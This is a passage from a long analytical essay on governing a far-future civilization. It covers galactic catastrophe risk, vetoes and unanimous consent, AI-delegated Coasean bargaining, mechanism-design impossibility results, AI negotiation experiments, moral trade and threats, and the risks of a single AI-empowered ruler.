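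Stone's examples include armed machines that copy themselves and spread through the galaxy. Vacuum decay is a more speculative example. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a violent enough event might tip a small region into a more stable one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Stone thinks a settlement might trigger such a disaster by accident or on purpose, for instance to end terrible suffering elsewhere.

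In the discussion of Stone's post, the philosopher Toby Ord sets out a simple model of the two effects. Each century, every settled planet has a 10% chance of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying all the others too. If at least one planet survives, its people can resettle the rest. The risk to the whole civilization is then:

| Settled planets | Risk of total destruction per century |
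|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.0007% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 63% |

The risk is lowest with about six planets, after which each additional planet adds more danger than protection. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, so six is not a recommendation, but the risk will fall and then rise as planets are added whenever some disasters are local and others reach everyone. If a civilization settled 100 billion star systems and wanted a total risk of 1% per century, each system could contribute only about one chance in ten trillion.

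Stone also argues that a disaster would eventually be almost certain, because even a tiny risk adds up across enough settlements and enough time. This holds unless the total risk falls fast enough. If it were 1% in the first century and fell by a tenth every century after that, the civilization would have about a 90% chance of surviving indefinitely. A growing civilization would find it difficult to keep the total falling, since the risk from each settlement would have to shrink faster than the number of settlements grew.

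### Whether defence can keep pace

Stone's original argument assumed that, at the limits of technology, attack would be stronger than defence. Lukas Finnveden, replying to the post, thinks defence is more likely to be stronger. Destroying something from a great distance requires concentrating energy on a small target, and the target can move unpredictably. An attacker four light years away sees where the target was four years ago, and a laser beam takes another four years to arrive, so the target has had eight years to move.

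Distance also helps by delaying attacks. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) quotes the political scientist Daniel Deudney's warning that energy weapons could cross the inner solar system about as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth. Deudney adds that they would lose this near-instant reach over the distances of the outer solar system and beyond. Rendall notes that the delay might not matter much if the energy still arrived, though it would give defenders more time.

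In a later post, Stone leans towards thinking that defence has the advantage. His estimate of the chance that any disaster could destroy a galactic civilization ranges from 20% to 70%, depending on the day. He also thinks the danger would be much smaller if advanced civilizations came to agree on the most important moral questions, because few would then run reckless experiments.

Vacuum decay would remain a risk even if defence generally had the advantage, because nobody could see a bubble coming at the speed of light or stop it. The disagreement here is about physics. Stone gave a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible. Finnveden pointed out that this figure came from a survey question about whether vacuum decay is possible in principle, and that respondents thought it much less likely that technology could ever cause it.

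The same distinction applies on Earth. If vaccines, filters and early detection keep pace with engineered diseases, countries could safely allow a good deal of research that their neighbours would ban. But if these defences lag by several years, research allowed in one country could endanger the others in the meantime.

### A narrow common prohibition

Stone's first proposal was a governance system that spreads with or ahead of every settlement, cannot be overthrown, knows every route to catastrophe and can block each one. He observed that some of these requirements "basically describe God". Such a system would end local freedom if it went wrong.

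More limited arrangements might be enough. Ord suggests a common constitution that bans attacks, advanced weapons and improper seizures of territory. He also suggests that most settlements might lack the means to cause a galaxy-wide disaster. In comments on governance in space, Stone describes giving every new settlement the same safety system and leaving it free in other respects. He also considers limiting how much energy and matter each civilization may own, but an enforcer strong enough to maintain the limit could become corrupt or cause the disaster itself.

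These arguments support local initiative with a common prohibition on acts that endanger everyone. A good local project would need only one correct actor to start it. The prohibition would apply when the harm could reach people everywhere and they could neither defend themselves nor escape by moving. It would not cover a strange religion, an unpopular tax or a foolish experiment whose effects stay inside the jurisdiction. The right to leave would need separate protection, particularly for children and any other minds that cannot exercise it.

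Letting each jurisdiction act for itself does little to help projects that need everyone to contribute, such as eradicating a disease. Groups that control separate shares of resources could still trade for some of the help they need.

Whether the prohibition is worth the risk of capture depends on how dangerous the permitted experiments would be without it. In the earlier example with 100 attempts, suppose an honest authority cuts the chance of catastrophe per attempt from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of success without catastrophe then rises from 36% to 90%. If a captured authority would ruin everything, creating the authority is an improvement as long as the chance of capture is below about 60%. But if each attempt has only a 0.1% risk to begin with, and the authority cuts it to 0.01%, the chance of capture must be below about 9%.

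## Whether AI could make near-unanimous consent cheap

When people can only act together, they could let everyone keep a veto and pay those who would lose from a project. If such payments were easy to arrange, good projects could win unanimous consent even if correct actors were rare.

The economist Ronald Coase set out the reasoning in 1960. Suppose a factory process earns its owner $500 a week and does $300 worth of harm to a neighbour, who has the right to stop it. Any weekly payment to the neighbour between $300 and $500 leaves both better off, so they have reason to agree on one. If the harm were $700, the owner could not afford the neighbour's consent and the process would stop. The neighbour would therefore block the process only if it did more harm than good. This assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase knew was rarely true.

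Several writers hope that AI will make the assumption nearly true. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier imagines that everyone has an AI delegate that knows their preferences and negotiates for them all day. In one example, a delivery lorry's delegate sees a higher price for entering a street where a child has asthma, and either pays the residents or takes another route. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, writes that AI is already "collapsing" the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements. In the chapter *The Coasean Singularity*, a group of economists also expects AI agents to reduce these costs dramatically.

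MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to the long-term future in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*. They think superintelligence could enable "iron-clad contracts" and make the cost of a deal extremely small relative to the gain. This would help moral trade, in which people with different values make an exchange that each side thinks leaves the world better. For example, a minority that cared about the welfare of digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat those minds well.

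### Five costs of agreement

An agreement can fail because of any of five costs:

- finding the people affected and the possible deals;
- learning what each person truly wants;
- trusting people to keep their promises;
- dividing the gain;
- conflict that no payment resolves.

AI could probably help most with finding people and deals, since AI delegates could search far more combinations than human negotiators can. But easier searching also finds more people with a claim. If 20 residents would once have objected to a building, and delegates now find 2,000 who would be slightly worse off, the developer needs 2,000 consents instead of 20.

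AI could also make promises easier to trust. Krier suggests automated escrow, which holds the money until both sides have done their part, with courts to settle disputes. However, a contract can only cover behaviour that others can check. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate more than is in their joint interest, because each firm's layoffs reduce the others' sales. They cannot solve this by bargaining, partly because no firm can observe how far its rivals have automated. Krier also acknowledges that a state can break its contracts because no higher authority can enforce them.

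Delegates could shorten the haggling over how to divide a gain, but there is no way to calculate which payment between $300 and $500 is right. The result also depends on who starts with which rights. Krier notes that a poor farmer might accept a low price for the right to pollute his land because he needs cash, and that people usually demand more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. He thinks courts and democratic politics should decide who holds which rights at the start.

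In some conflicts, the parties have nothing to trade. Krier accepts that delegates cannot bargain with someone who intends to release a pathogen, and leaves that problem to the police and the state. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two people who care about worship but worship different gods. If each wants all the available resources for their own god, no shared use of them will satisfy both.

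Learning what people truly want may look like an ideal task for AI. It is also where economists have proved the most discouraging results.

### Two people and one object

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that a buyer and a seller will sometimes miss a worthwhile deal if neither knows what the object is worth to the other. The proof assumes that both can refuse, that nobody else contributes money, and that their values are independent. It also assumes that the ranges of possible values overlap, so a deal is not guaranteed to be worthwhile.

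Suppose each person's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The difficulty arises as follows:

1. The seller can hope for a better price by claiming a higher value, and the buyer by claiming a lower one.
2. One way to make honesty pay is to charge the buyer the seller's stated value and pay the seller the buyer's stated value. Neither can then improve their own price by lying.
3. If the object is worth $40 to the seller and $70 to the buyer, the buyer pays $40 and the seller receives $70. Somebody else has to supply the missing $30.
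4. No cleverer procedure avoids the shortfall. For these values, the smallest subsidy that makes every worthwhile deal happen averages $16.67, which is as large as the average gain from trade itself.

Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $25. In a simple game that achieves this, both people name a price and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's is higher. A seller who values the object at $50 will ask for about $58, and a buyer who values it at $60 will offer about $48, so they miss a deal that would have gained them a combined $10.

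The damage is moderate with two people, who miss 44% of the worthwhile deals but only 16% of the total gain, because the missed deals are the least valuable. The result is also less general than economists once thought. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that it depends on a standard assumption about how people value money, and that two people can trade efficiently if they dislike risk enough.

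### Why larger groups fail

The outlook is much worse when many people must all agree. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everyone's consent, where each person's gain or loss is private and independent of the others'. Under very mild conditions, the probability that the group approves a worthwhile project goes to zero as the group grows. They give an example where this happens even though everyone knows the project is worthwhile.

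For example, a developer might be willing to pay up to $60 per resident for a project that needs every resident's consent. Each resident's loss from the project is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and only that resident knows it. If there is only one resident, the developer can offer $60, and the resident accepts if their loss is less than that. A resident who accepts loses $30 on average, half the payment.

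The same ratio applies to larger groups. Residents with small losses can pretend to have large ones, so a procedure that keeps them honest has to pay them more than they lose. For these values, payments must average at least twice the losses in the cases where the project goes ahead. So the developer's $60 is enough only if the losses in those cases average $30 or less, but in a large group residents' losses nearly always average about $50.

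The table compares how often the project is worthwhile with how often it can go ahead under the best possible procedure, even if the developer keeps no profit:

| Residents | The project is worthwhile | The project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 68% | 41% |
| 3 | 72% | 29% |
| 10 | 86% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 94% | 0.2% |

With 100 residents, the project is worthwhile more than 99.9% of the time, but it has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of going ahead.

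*The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information* (Lehrer and Neeman, 2000) explains why people have less reason to be honest in larger groups. People who would lose from a deal exaggerate their losses, and people who would gain understate their gains. Their only reason to be honest is that a lie might block a deal they want. In a group of two, a resident who claims an extra $20 raises the average claim by $10. In a group of 1,000, the same lie raises it by two cents and will almost never change whether the deal goes through.

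In this theory, people veto only offers that would leave them worse off than the status quo, so the failure occurs even without holdouts. Holdouts would make the failure worse.

Lehrer and Neeman cite American oil fields as a real example. Owners above a shared field can usually recover more oil by running it as one unit, and they generally agreed on this. Yet more than a century after the first American discovery of petroleum in 1859, as many as 60% of the fields in Oklahoma and 80% of those in Texas were not completely unified.

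Large numbers have the opposite effect in an ordinary market, where trade becomes almost fully efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows, according to the survey of earlier work in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*. Residents whose consent the rule requires do not compete with one another as those buyers and sellers do.

### Compulsion, subsidy and correlated values

Removing the right to refuse solves much of the problem. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) discusses procedures that get honest answers, choose the efficient project and balance the budget, as long as nobody can withdraw after learning their own value. A majority vote also compels people, but more crudely. If the developer offered $60 to every resident, about 60% would vote yes, and the others would lose up to $40 each. *Efficiency and exclusion in collective action allocations*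 (Dearden, 1997) observes that under majority rule a large group may have to take an extreme amount from the minority.

People might agree in advance to be compelled. A resident who doesn't yet know their loss expects to lose $50 on average and receive $60, so all the residents could agree to a binding rule before any project comes up. But a resident whose loss turned out to be $90 would want to withdraw. Iron-clad contracts could be most useful here, because they would hold residents to a procedure they had accepted earlier. Each resident would have given up a veto over individual projects in exchange for a say in writing the rule.

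An outside subsidy can also secure consent. Every resident would accept $100, but the developer would pay only $60, so someone else would have to add $40 per resident to obtain an average gain of $10. The subsidy is not wasted, since the residents receive it, but taxpayers would have to either volunteer the money or be forced to pay it.

A cleverer solution uses correlated values. If neighbours tend to suffer similar losses, an organizer can compare each person's claim with the neighbours' claims and use rewards and fines to make exaggeration unprofitable. In theory, even a slight correlation is enough. Lehrer and Neeman doubt that this would work in large groups, because the organizer would need to know what each person believes about particular others. Hellwig warns that such schemes tend to fail when the organizer's assumptions are slightly wrong.

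Dearden studies another remedy, excluding people from a project if they claim to value it too little. Someone who wants to use a toll road then has less reason to pretend they don't. Exclusion cannot help with a project such as cooling the planet, which affects people whether they pay or not.

Krier's remedy for absurd demands is a voluntary bargaining club. Each homeowner privately tells the software the lowest payment they would accept, and the developer receives one offer at a common price. Krier argues that exaggerating would only risk losing the deal. But if every member must accept the price, it has to be at least the highest stated minimum, so the member who states that minimum can raise the price by exaggerating. Even if everyone were honest, the highest minimum among the 20 residents in the example would average about $95, and the chance that $60 would satisfy them all would be one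 in 27,000.

Krier would also charge people for blocking. Owners who named a high price would pay a regular tax on it. At 1% a year, a homeowner who demanded $10 million would owe $100,000 annually. A coalition that vetoed a project would have to compensate those who had wanted it. These charges would discourage bluffing, but they would also fall on residents who really would lose a lot. Because its holders would have to pay to use it, this veto would be weaker than the one Coase's neighbour had.

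### Whether a delegate could prove a loss

If residents could prove their losses, the private information behind these results would disappear, even if disclosure were voluntary. Residents with the largest losses would want to prove them. Others would then have reason to assume that anyone who stayed silent had less to lose, so residents with moderate losses would want to prove theirs too.

AI delegates could supply some of this proof. To protect privacy, Krier proposes zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A resident might also use one to show that they work from home or that a doctor has diagnosed them with asthma. The proof would be only as reliable as the record it drew on, and there is no record of how much a resident would miss the view from a window.

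A delegate that had known its owner for years might estimate that loss better than any document could. But the owner could inflate the estimate by complaining to the delegate about the view for months before the negotiation, or by choosing a delegate known for generous estimates. For others to believe the delegate, it would have to report a small loss honestly even when the owner would gain from exaggerating it. But Krier wants delegates to be tireless advocates for their owners, and a loyal advocate would not reveal that a loss was small.

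Perhaps people would accept delegates that never lie if everyone else had to use them too. That would require a common rule and someone to inspect the delegates. Even if every delegate were honest, people would still have to agree on how to divide the gain. A resident known to lose only $20 could still demand $500 if the project needed their consent.

### From shared statements to real trades

AI has already helped small groups agree on written statements. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published tests of the "Habermas Machine", a system built at Google DeepMind. Participants wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted a statement intended to win broad support, the participants criticized it, and the system revised it. Across the studies, involving 5,734 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.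 Their views also tended to converge.

This is useful when people mean well but misunderstand each other. But people can endorse a statement without giving anything up. Every resident of a town could endorse a statement that it needs more homes and still refuse to have them built next door.

Trade experiments come closer to testing consent when people have something to lose. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each received $100 and told an AI agent what they wanted to buy and sell, in an interview of less than ten minutes. The agents then traded in a marketplace without consulting the employees. The employees exchanged the actual goods after one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

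The company secretly ran other versions in which a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, traded for some people and Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable, traded for others. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, against a median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

People with the weaker agent hardly noticed their disadvantage. They rated their deals 4.06 on average, on a scale where 4 meant a fair deal, compared with 4.05 for people with the stronger agent. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference. The participants were volunteers from one company trading small items, so the amounts may not generalize, but buyers with weaker agents also paid roughly 2% more in the simulated consumer markets of *The Automated but Risky Game*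 (2025).

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested models from different companies in simulated supply chains. When Google's Gemini-3-Pro bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Gemini took 54% of the gain as the buyer and 57% as the seller. How much delay hurt each side mattered more than the choice of model. Buyers took 81% of the gain when delay hurt them less than it hurt the sellers, and 46% when it hurt them more. Better software may therefore do little for a poor household that needs money this week.

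Agents also have trouble using what they know. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood it early and accurately but did not reliably get better deals. Opening offers influenced the final agreements more than the two sides' priorities did. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) let agents write their own contracts and found that they performed poorly when their positions were unequal.

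More capable models may overcome these weaknesses, but the problem of many vetoes will remain. Each sale in Project Deal needed the consent of only two agents, and a seller who was refused could try another buyer. A closer test of the problem would give 20 agents a veto each and losses known only to themselves, then measure how often they approved a worthwhile project.

### Better bargainers on both sides

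Delegates that are better at making deals will also be better at holding out. In the game described in *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026), a requester tries to raise money from a holder, which starts with $100, can refuse, and has instructions to keep as much as it can. Fifteen agents played one another. In an analysis that excluded the agents most likely to exaggerate the difference, the choice of holder explained 22% of the variation in results and the choice of requester only 4%.

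Current language models may accept offers unusually often. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and programs that calculated the most profitable move. The language models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, while the calculating programs often refused. Owners who learn this will want agents that refuse more often. Such an agent may do better against an opponent that accepts most offers, but if every owner uses one, the group will reach fewer agreements.

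Delegates could also help people hold out together. Krier hopes that the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition and name a single, non-negotiable price for accepting a factory's pollution. This would protect people whom a company could otherwise ignore. But landowners could use the same technique to block a hospital until it paid them most of its value. Contracts that nobody can break have a similar double use, because they make threats as believable as promises.

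A delegate may also misstate what its owner wants. In *Agentic Interactions*, Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person, and depended heavily on who wrote the instructions. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025) uses the term "machine fluency" for the ability to instruct an agent well, and describes a "specification hazard" in delegation.

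In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. He could presumably resell it. Consent to an irreversible project is harder to undo, so a delegate that wrongly consented could do far more harm than one that wrongly refused. Owners could require their own approval for such decisions, but they would then have to read and understand each proposal. With thousands of people involved, this would bring back much of the work the delegates were supposed to remove.

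## How many correct actors a near-best future needs

AI may make it easy for two people to bargain without making it any easier for hundreds to agree unanimously. But a good future may not require unanimity if people with accurate moral views can act alone and trade for the rest of what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is the most likely route to a near-best future.

"Near-best" here loosely means a future that achieves most of the value it could have. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "mostly-great" future. Their essay is part of the series *Better Futures*, in which MacAskill (2025) sets the bar for "mostly-great" at half the value of a best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. The series uses "near-best" only for futures that achieve at least 90% of that value.

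They think even the lower bar is high. A society could abolish poverty and disease and still miss most of the possible value, for instance because it relied on digital servants whose lives went badly. In a summary of the essay, Will MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5–10% of what it could be. This is his personal best guess at an average, so it could reflect a small chance of an excellent future and a large chance of a mediocre one. He had put the figure below 1% in an earlier book, and raised it partly because of the prospect of trade.

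### Why most people may not aim for it

Most people already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this weak evidence that values will converge, because these things help with almost any aim. Once technology can supply them to everyone, people will have to choose between final ends. For example, a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might be unvarying bliss with few desires, which someone who values the satisfaction of desires would consider a poor life.

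Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide, since much of it came from mistreated groups who demanded better, and some groups can't do that. People kill about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot organize. Companies could design digital minds that never complain, and people who are never born cannot object.

Superintelligent advisers could correct factual errors and bad reasoning, but only for people who want to be corrected. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook. Great wealth might make people generous by satisfying all their selfish wants, but billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their fortunes would earn at a 5% return.

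MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue more generally that if there are objective moral truths, they may be so strange that people who learn them do not want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different intuitions have little reason to reach the same moral views. Two people who both want to maximize happiness could still disagree about which minds to create and which experiences to give them.

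All this supports the premise that correct actors are few, but doesn't establish how few. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates how common they are by multiplying three guesses: the share of people committed to doing the most good with most of their resources (0.1–50%), the share of those who would reflect in the right way (10–50%), and the share of those who start from the right intuitions (1–100%). The product ranges from one person in a million to one in four, and at the top of that range correct actors would not be rare.

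### What the trade argument assumes

A collector with a small share of the world's wealth could own most of the surviving coins that show Julius Caesar, because other people care less about them. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the same idea to galaxies. Suppose most people want a comfortable human civilization in the Milky Way, while a minority want as many happy lives as possible anywhere. If the majority keep the Milky Way and the minority take the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. The minority could be tiny, though MacAskill and Moorhouse do not consider groups smaller than one person in a million.

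This works only if each group has an initiative right over its own share of resources, so that it can use the share as it thinks best, and no outsider can veto that use. Each group must also have a veto over losing its share, which nobody may take without its consent. A trade then needs agreement only from those who take part in it.

The argument also assumes that somebody enforces contracts and that correct actors own something to begin with. It doesn't apply if others can take what they have. MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out futures settled by force because they see no reason people with the right moral views would be more likely to win.

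### Four arrangements for 100 actors

Suppose 100 actors will decide the future, and each independently has a 1% chance of being correct. Their chance of a good outcome depends on how they share control:

| Who decides | Correct actors required | Probability of having them |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler, picked at random | that one | 1% |
| Everyone, on a joint project | all 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| A simple majority | at least 51 | about 6 × 10⁻⁷⁴ |
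| Each actor, over a separate share, with trade | at least one | 63% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰. The second and third are practically zero, though not every approval has to come from a correct actor.

The 63% is only the chance that at least one actor with resources is correct. On average one actor in 100 is correct, so correct actors control an average of 1% of the resources. If value rises in proportion to resources, and the other actors' shares produce no value, the average result without trade is 1% of the possible value. A single ruler gives the same average, with a 1% chance of achieving all the possible value, so dividing the resources makes some success more likely but smaller.

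The result is much better if value levels off as resources increase. If 1% of the resources is enough to achieve 90% of the possible value, separate shares achieve at least 57% on average, while one ruler still achieves about 1%.

The 63% also depends on the actors judging independently. If they formed ten groups whose members always thought alike, it would fall to about 10%. If correct actors were one in a million, the chance that 100 powerholders include at least one would be only 0.01%. It would take a million powerholders to get back to 63%.

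### When others want the same resources

Correct actors with a small share of resources can trade for a much larger one only if other people place little value on what they want. Forethought models this with a future auction of space resources. Easygoing actors want a good life near home, so they don't drive up the price of distant galaxies. Correct actors want those galaxies, but so do rivals with other open-ended plans, such as keeping space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. If there are B correct actors and R rivals, all with equal resources, the correct actors get B/(B + R) of the distant galaxies, and Forethought treats that fraction as the share of value achieved.

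Let p be the chance that an actor is correct and q the chance that an actor is a rival. With 100 actors, the average share of value is

p/(p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)¹⁰⁰)

When p is 1%, this gives:

| Chance that each actor is a rival | Average share of value achieved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 63% |
| 1% | 43% |
| 9% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% |

If everyone else is a rival, separate shares do no better on average than a ruler picked at random. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess very roughly that altruists' share of the people with open-ended aims would be ten times their share of the whole population. If the same held for correct actors, and they were 1% of the population, they would be 10% of the bidders, as in the third row.

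Rivals could also become more common, because people who have satisfied their ordinary wants may turn to wants that have no limit, such as owning more galaxies than a neighbour. Two such people would gain little by cooperating. Even if they found a use for their galaxies that suited both almost perfectly, neither could do more than about twice as well as alone.

Some actors might want to destroy what the others build. Forethought considers this too, on the assumption that one destroyer reduces all value to zero. Suppose one person in 10,000 is correct and one in 10,000 is a rival. The next table compares a world without destroyers with one where they are one in a million:

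| Powerholders | Value without destroyers | Value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 1 million | 50% | 18% |
| 10 million | 50% | 0.002% |

Forethought uses its own guesses about these rates to estimate that the best number of powerholders is between about 10,000 and a million. It thinks one person is rather unlikely to be able to destroy so much, and that other arguments favour spreading power more widely. With a working ban on acts that endanger everyone, the middle column would apply instead of the last, so the case for many independent owners also supports that one shared veto.

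The model assumes that powerholders differ as much as people picked at random. A hundred colleagues who seized power together would probably share a background and many opinions, so they would count as far fewer than 100 people picked at random.

### Goods that everyone values a little

One premise of the argument for scarce vetoes was that ambitious good projects need joint consent. If each owner controls a separate share, a project that one owner can carry out alone doesn't need joint consent, but some of the best projects may need almost everybody's money.

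Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a million people who each own a galaxy and can fill it either with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values a little, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. If each person decides alone, they will all simulate themselves. If they all choose the shared good instead, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better by their own standards.

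These people only need to care slightly about the same thing, and they don't have to put morality first. This is much less demanding than being a correct actor. If Forethought is right, a near-best future may depend more on whether people's shared goal is good than on how many of them are altruists.

Each owner would prefer that the others switch while they keep their own galaxy. An assurance contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes the temptation to hold out, but it gives everyone a veto. If each of the million people independently signs with a probability of 99.9999%, the chance that all of them sign is only 37%.

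Lowering the threshold brings back the temptation to free-ride. In the appendices to *Moral public goods are a big deal*, Forethought models a contract that needs 90% of people to sign and costs each signatory $1. With 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own, the contract takes effect about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it 0.001% as much, the contract takes effect 0.001% of the time, even though success would give each of them a benefit worth $900. People who expected such contracts might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the good and avoid paying.

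Forethought therefore favours a government that can tax everyone and spend the money on goods that voters choose. This conflicts with the rights the trade argument assumes, because owners could not veto losing part of their share.

A tax could still be worthwhile for a correct minority. In the example of 100 actors, if value is proportional to resources, nobody trades, and other private uses are worthless, correct actors achieve 1% of the best possible value on average. A tax of one half would reduce this to 0.5% but put half of all resources into the shared good. The total would rise if resources spent on the shared good produced more than a hundredth of the value they would produce in the best use. The minority would lose if voters chose something worthless or harmful. Forethought mentions empty nature reserves and excessive punishment of wrongdoers as possible choices.

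The case for pooling also depends on whether people spend more on shared goods when those goods become cheaper. Many people today give a fairly fixed share of their income to charity, however much good each dollar does. If that continues, lower prices will not lead people to spend more. If people cannot coordinate at all, dividing resources widely may reduce spending on shared goods, because satisfying one dictator's selfish wants takes fewer resources than satisfying those of a million separate owners.

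### Threats

Trade can also turn into extortion. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not. Alice commits to mistreating large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. People with the right moral views may also be less willing to make such threats, and could lose most of their resources to people who make them.

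Threats that someone carries out are worse still. In draft work, MacAskill estimates that harms such as suffering should count between 4 and 10 times as heavily as comparable goods. By that estimate, if 1% of all resources went into carrying out threats, the harm would cancel the good that 4–10% of resources could do. The loss would be larger if some harms take fewer resources to create than comparable goods.

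How much threats matter depends on which moral view is correct. If value levels off as resources grow, and goods in one place can offset harms in another, MacAskill and Moorhouse think a near-best future is likely even with some threats. They think it is unlikely if harms are counted separately from goods or weigh much more than them. If value is proportional to resources, the prospects are uncertain even without threats, because others compete for the same resources.

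A veto can also serve as a threat, as when Hungary held up the loan to Ukraine. But someone who holds only a veto can threaten nothing worse than the default. If the default is that nobody builds a new telescope, the others can refuse the demand and live without the telescope. If the default is a war over space, the threat is as serious as any. The rights behind moral trade remove this kind of extortion but allow a worse one, because an owner with complete freedom inside a share of the universe is not limited to the default and can threaten to create whatever the others would hate most.

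A law against threats would help, but someone would have to enforce it inside every share. MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that different groups would agree to such a law or that it would last.

### Atrocities and bans

An owner whom nobody can overrule could fill a galaxy with suffering minds. If vetoes cover only joint actions, nobody could veto this, because the owner can act alone. The premise that vetoes stop catastrophic acts would then be false.

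People who object could pay the owner to stop, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a minority who care about digital minds to pay for better treatment of them. The price might be low if the owner is merely indifferent. But payment rewards anyone willing to commit an atrocity, and the victims have nothing to pay with, so other people need the power to forbid some uses outright.

The same power could forbid the best uses. MacAskill compares this danger to current drug laws. Most rich countries have banned MDMA and psychedelics, which someone who values only pleasure might consider among the best things money can buy. A future majority might ban something far more valuable because its members found it strange or distasteful.

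Changing how many actors must consent to a ban doesn't solve this. If all 100 must consent, the torturer can block the ban. If 51 are enough, 51 actors who dislike an excellent project can stop it. If 90 are needed, any 11 actors can block a ban. A cruel faction could gather that many, but the one correct actor expected among the 100 could not protect an excellent project alone.

A constitution could instead list the forbidden acts, such as creating minds that suffer and cannot leave, and let owners do anything else. A short list would give a majority less power to ban good projects, but it would also miss harms nobody had foreseen. Courts would have to decide doubtful cases, including which minds can suffer, and a mistake about that could allow an atrocity or block a very good project.

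### What safety is worth

If vetoes make both disaster and the best futures less likely, their value depends partly on how much there is to gain from avoiding disaster and from reaching the best futures. MacAskill gives an example in which we have an 80% chance of surviving the century, and surviving futures achieve 10% of their potential on average. Removing all risk to survival would add 2 percentage points of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 points, or 36 times as much. He thinks improving surviving futures is probably harder than removing the risk, so the ratio does not show where effort would achieve most.

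With the same numbers, suppose a veto rule raised the chance of survival from 80% to 90%. The rule would be an improvement only if it reduced the average value of surviving futures by less than a ninth, from 10% to no lower than 8.9%. A general veto over ambitious projects could easily reduce it by more than that. A veto limited to a few acts that could kill everyone probably would not, since few good projects depend on those acts.

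People who expect surviving futures to achieve much more of their potential than in MacAskill's example should accept more vetoes. If those futures achieved 80% of it, survival would be worth eight times as much as in his example, and there would be little left to gain by taking risks.

### Whether one ruler would find the good

MacAskill and Moorhouse were surprised by how many readers of their drafts thought that even a global dictator would have a good chance of bringing about a near-best future, by learning what is truly valuable, coming to care about it and then pursuing it.

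Convergence of this kind would help the other arrangements too. If each of the 100 actors independently had a 60% chance of becoming correct, a single ruler would be correct 60% of the time, and a majority would be correct 97% of the time. With separate shares, correct actors would hold 60% of the resources on average, even before any trade. Confidence in convergence makes a dictator less alarming, but a dictator is better than these arrangements only if holding all the power improves a person's judgment, or if shared power leads to disasters that a single ruler would avoid.

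Seth Herd argues for both in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few* (2026), a debate with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it. Past rulers had to fear that rivals would overthrow and kill them, but someone whose superintelligence could defeat any challenge would not. Herd thinks most people wish others well more than they wish them harm, and that a ruler with such a superintelligence could make everyone better off just by asking it to. He suspects that fewer than 1% of people are simply sadistic, but acknowledges that such people are overrepresented among the powerful.

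One commenter replies that comfort makes people complacent, and compares the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and never has to grow up. The ruler's views might also depend on which ideas the AI presented most attractively. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an openly one-sided essay, raises the older worry that such power corrupts whoever holds it. No ruler has ever been this secure, so we can't settle the matter by looking at history.

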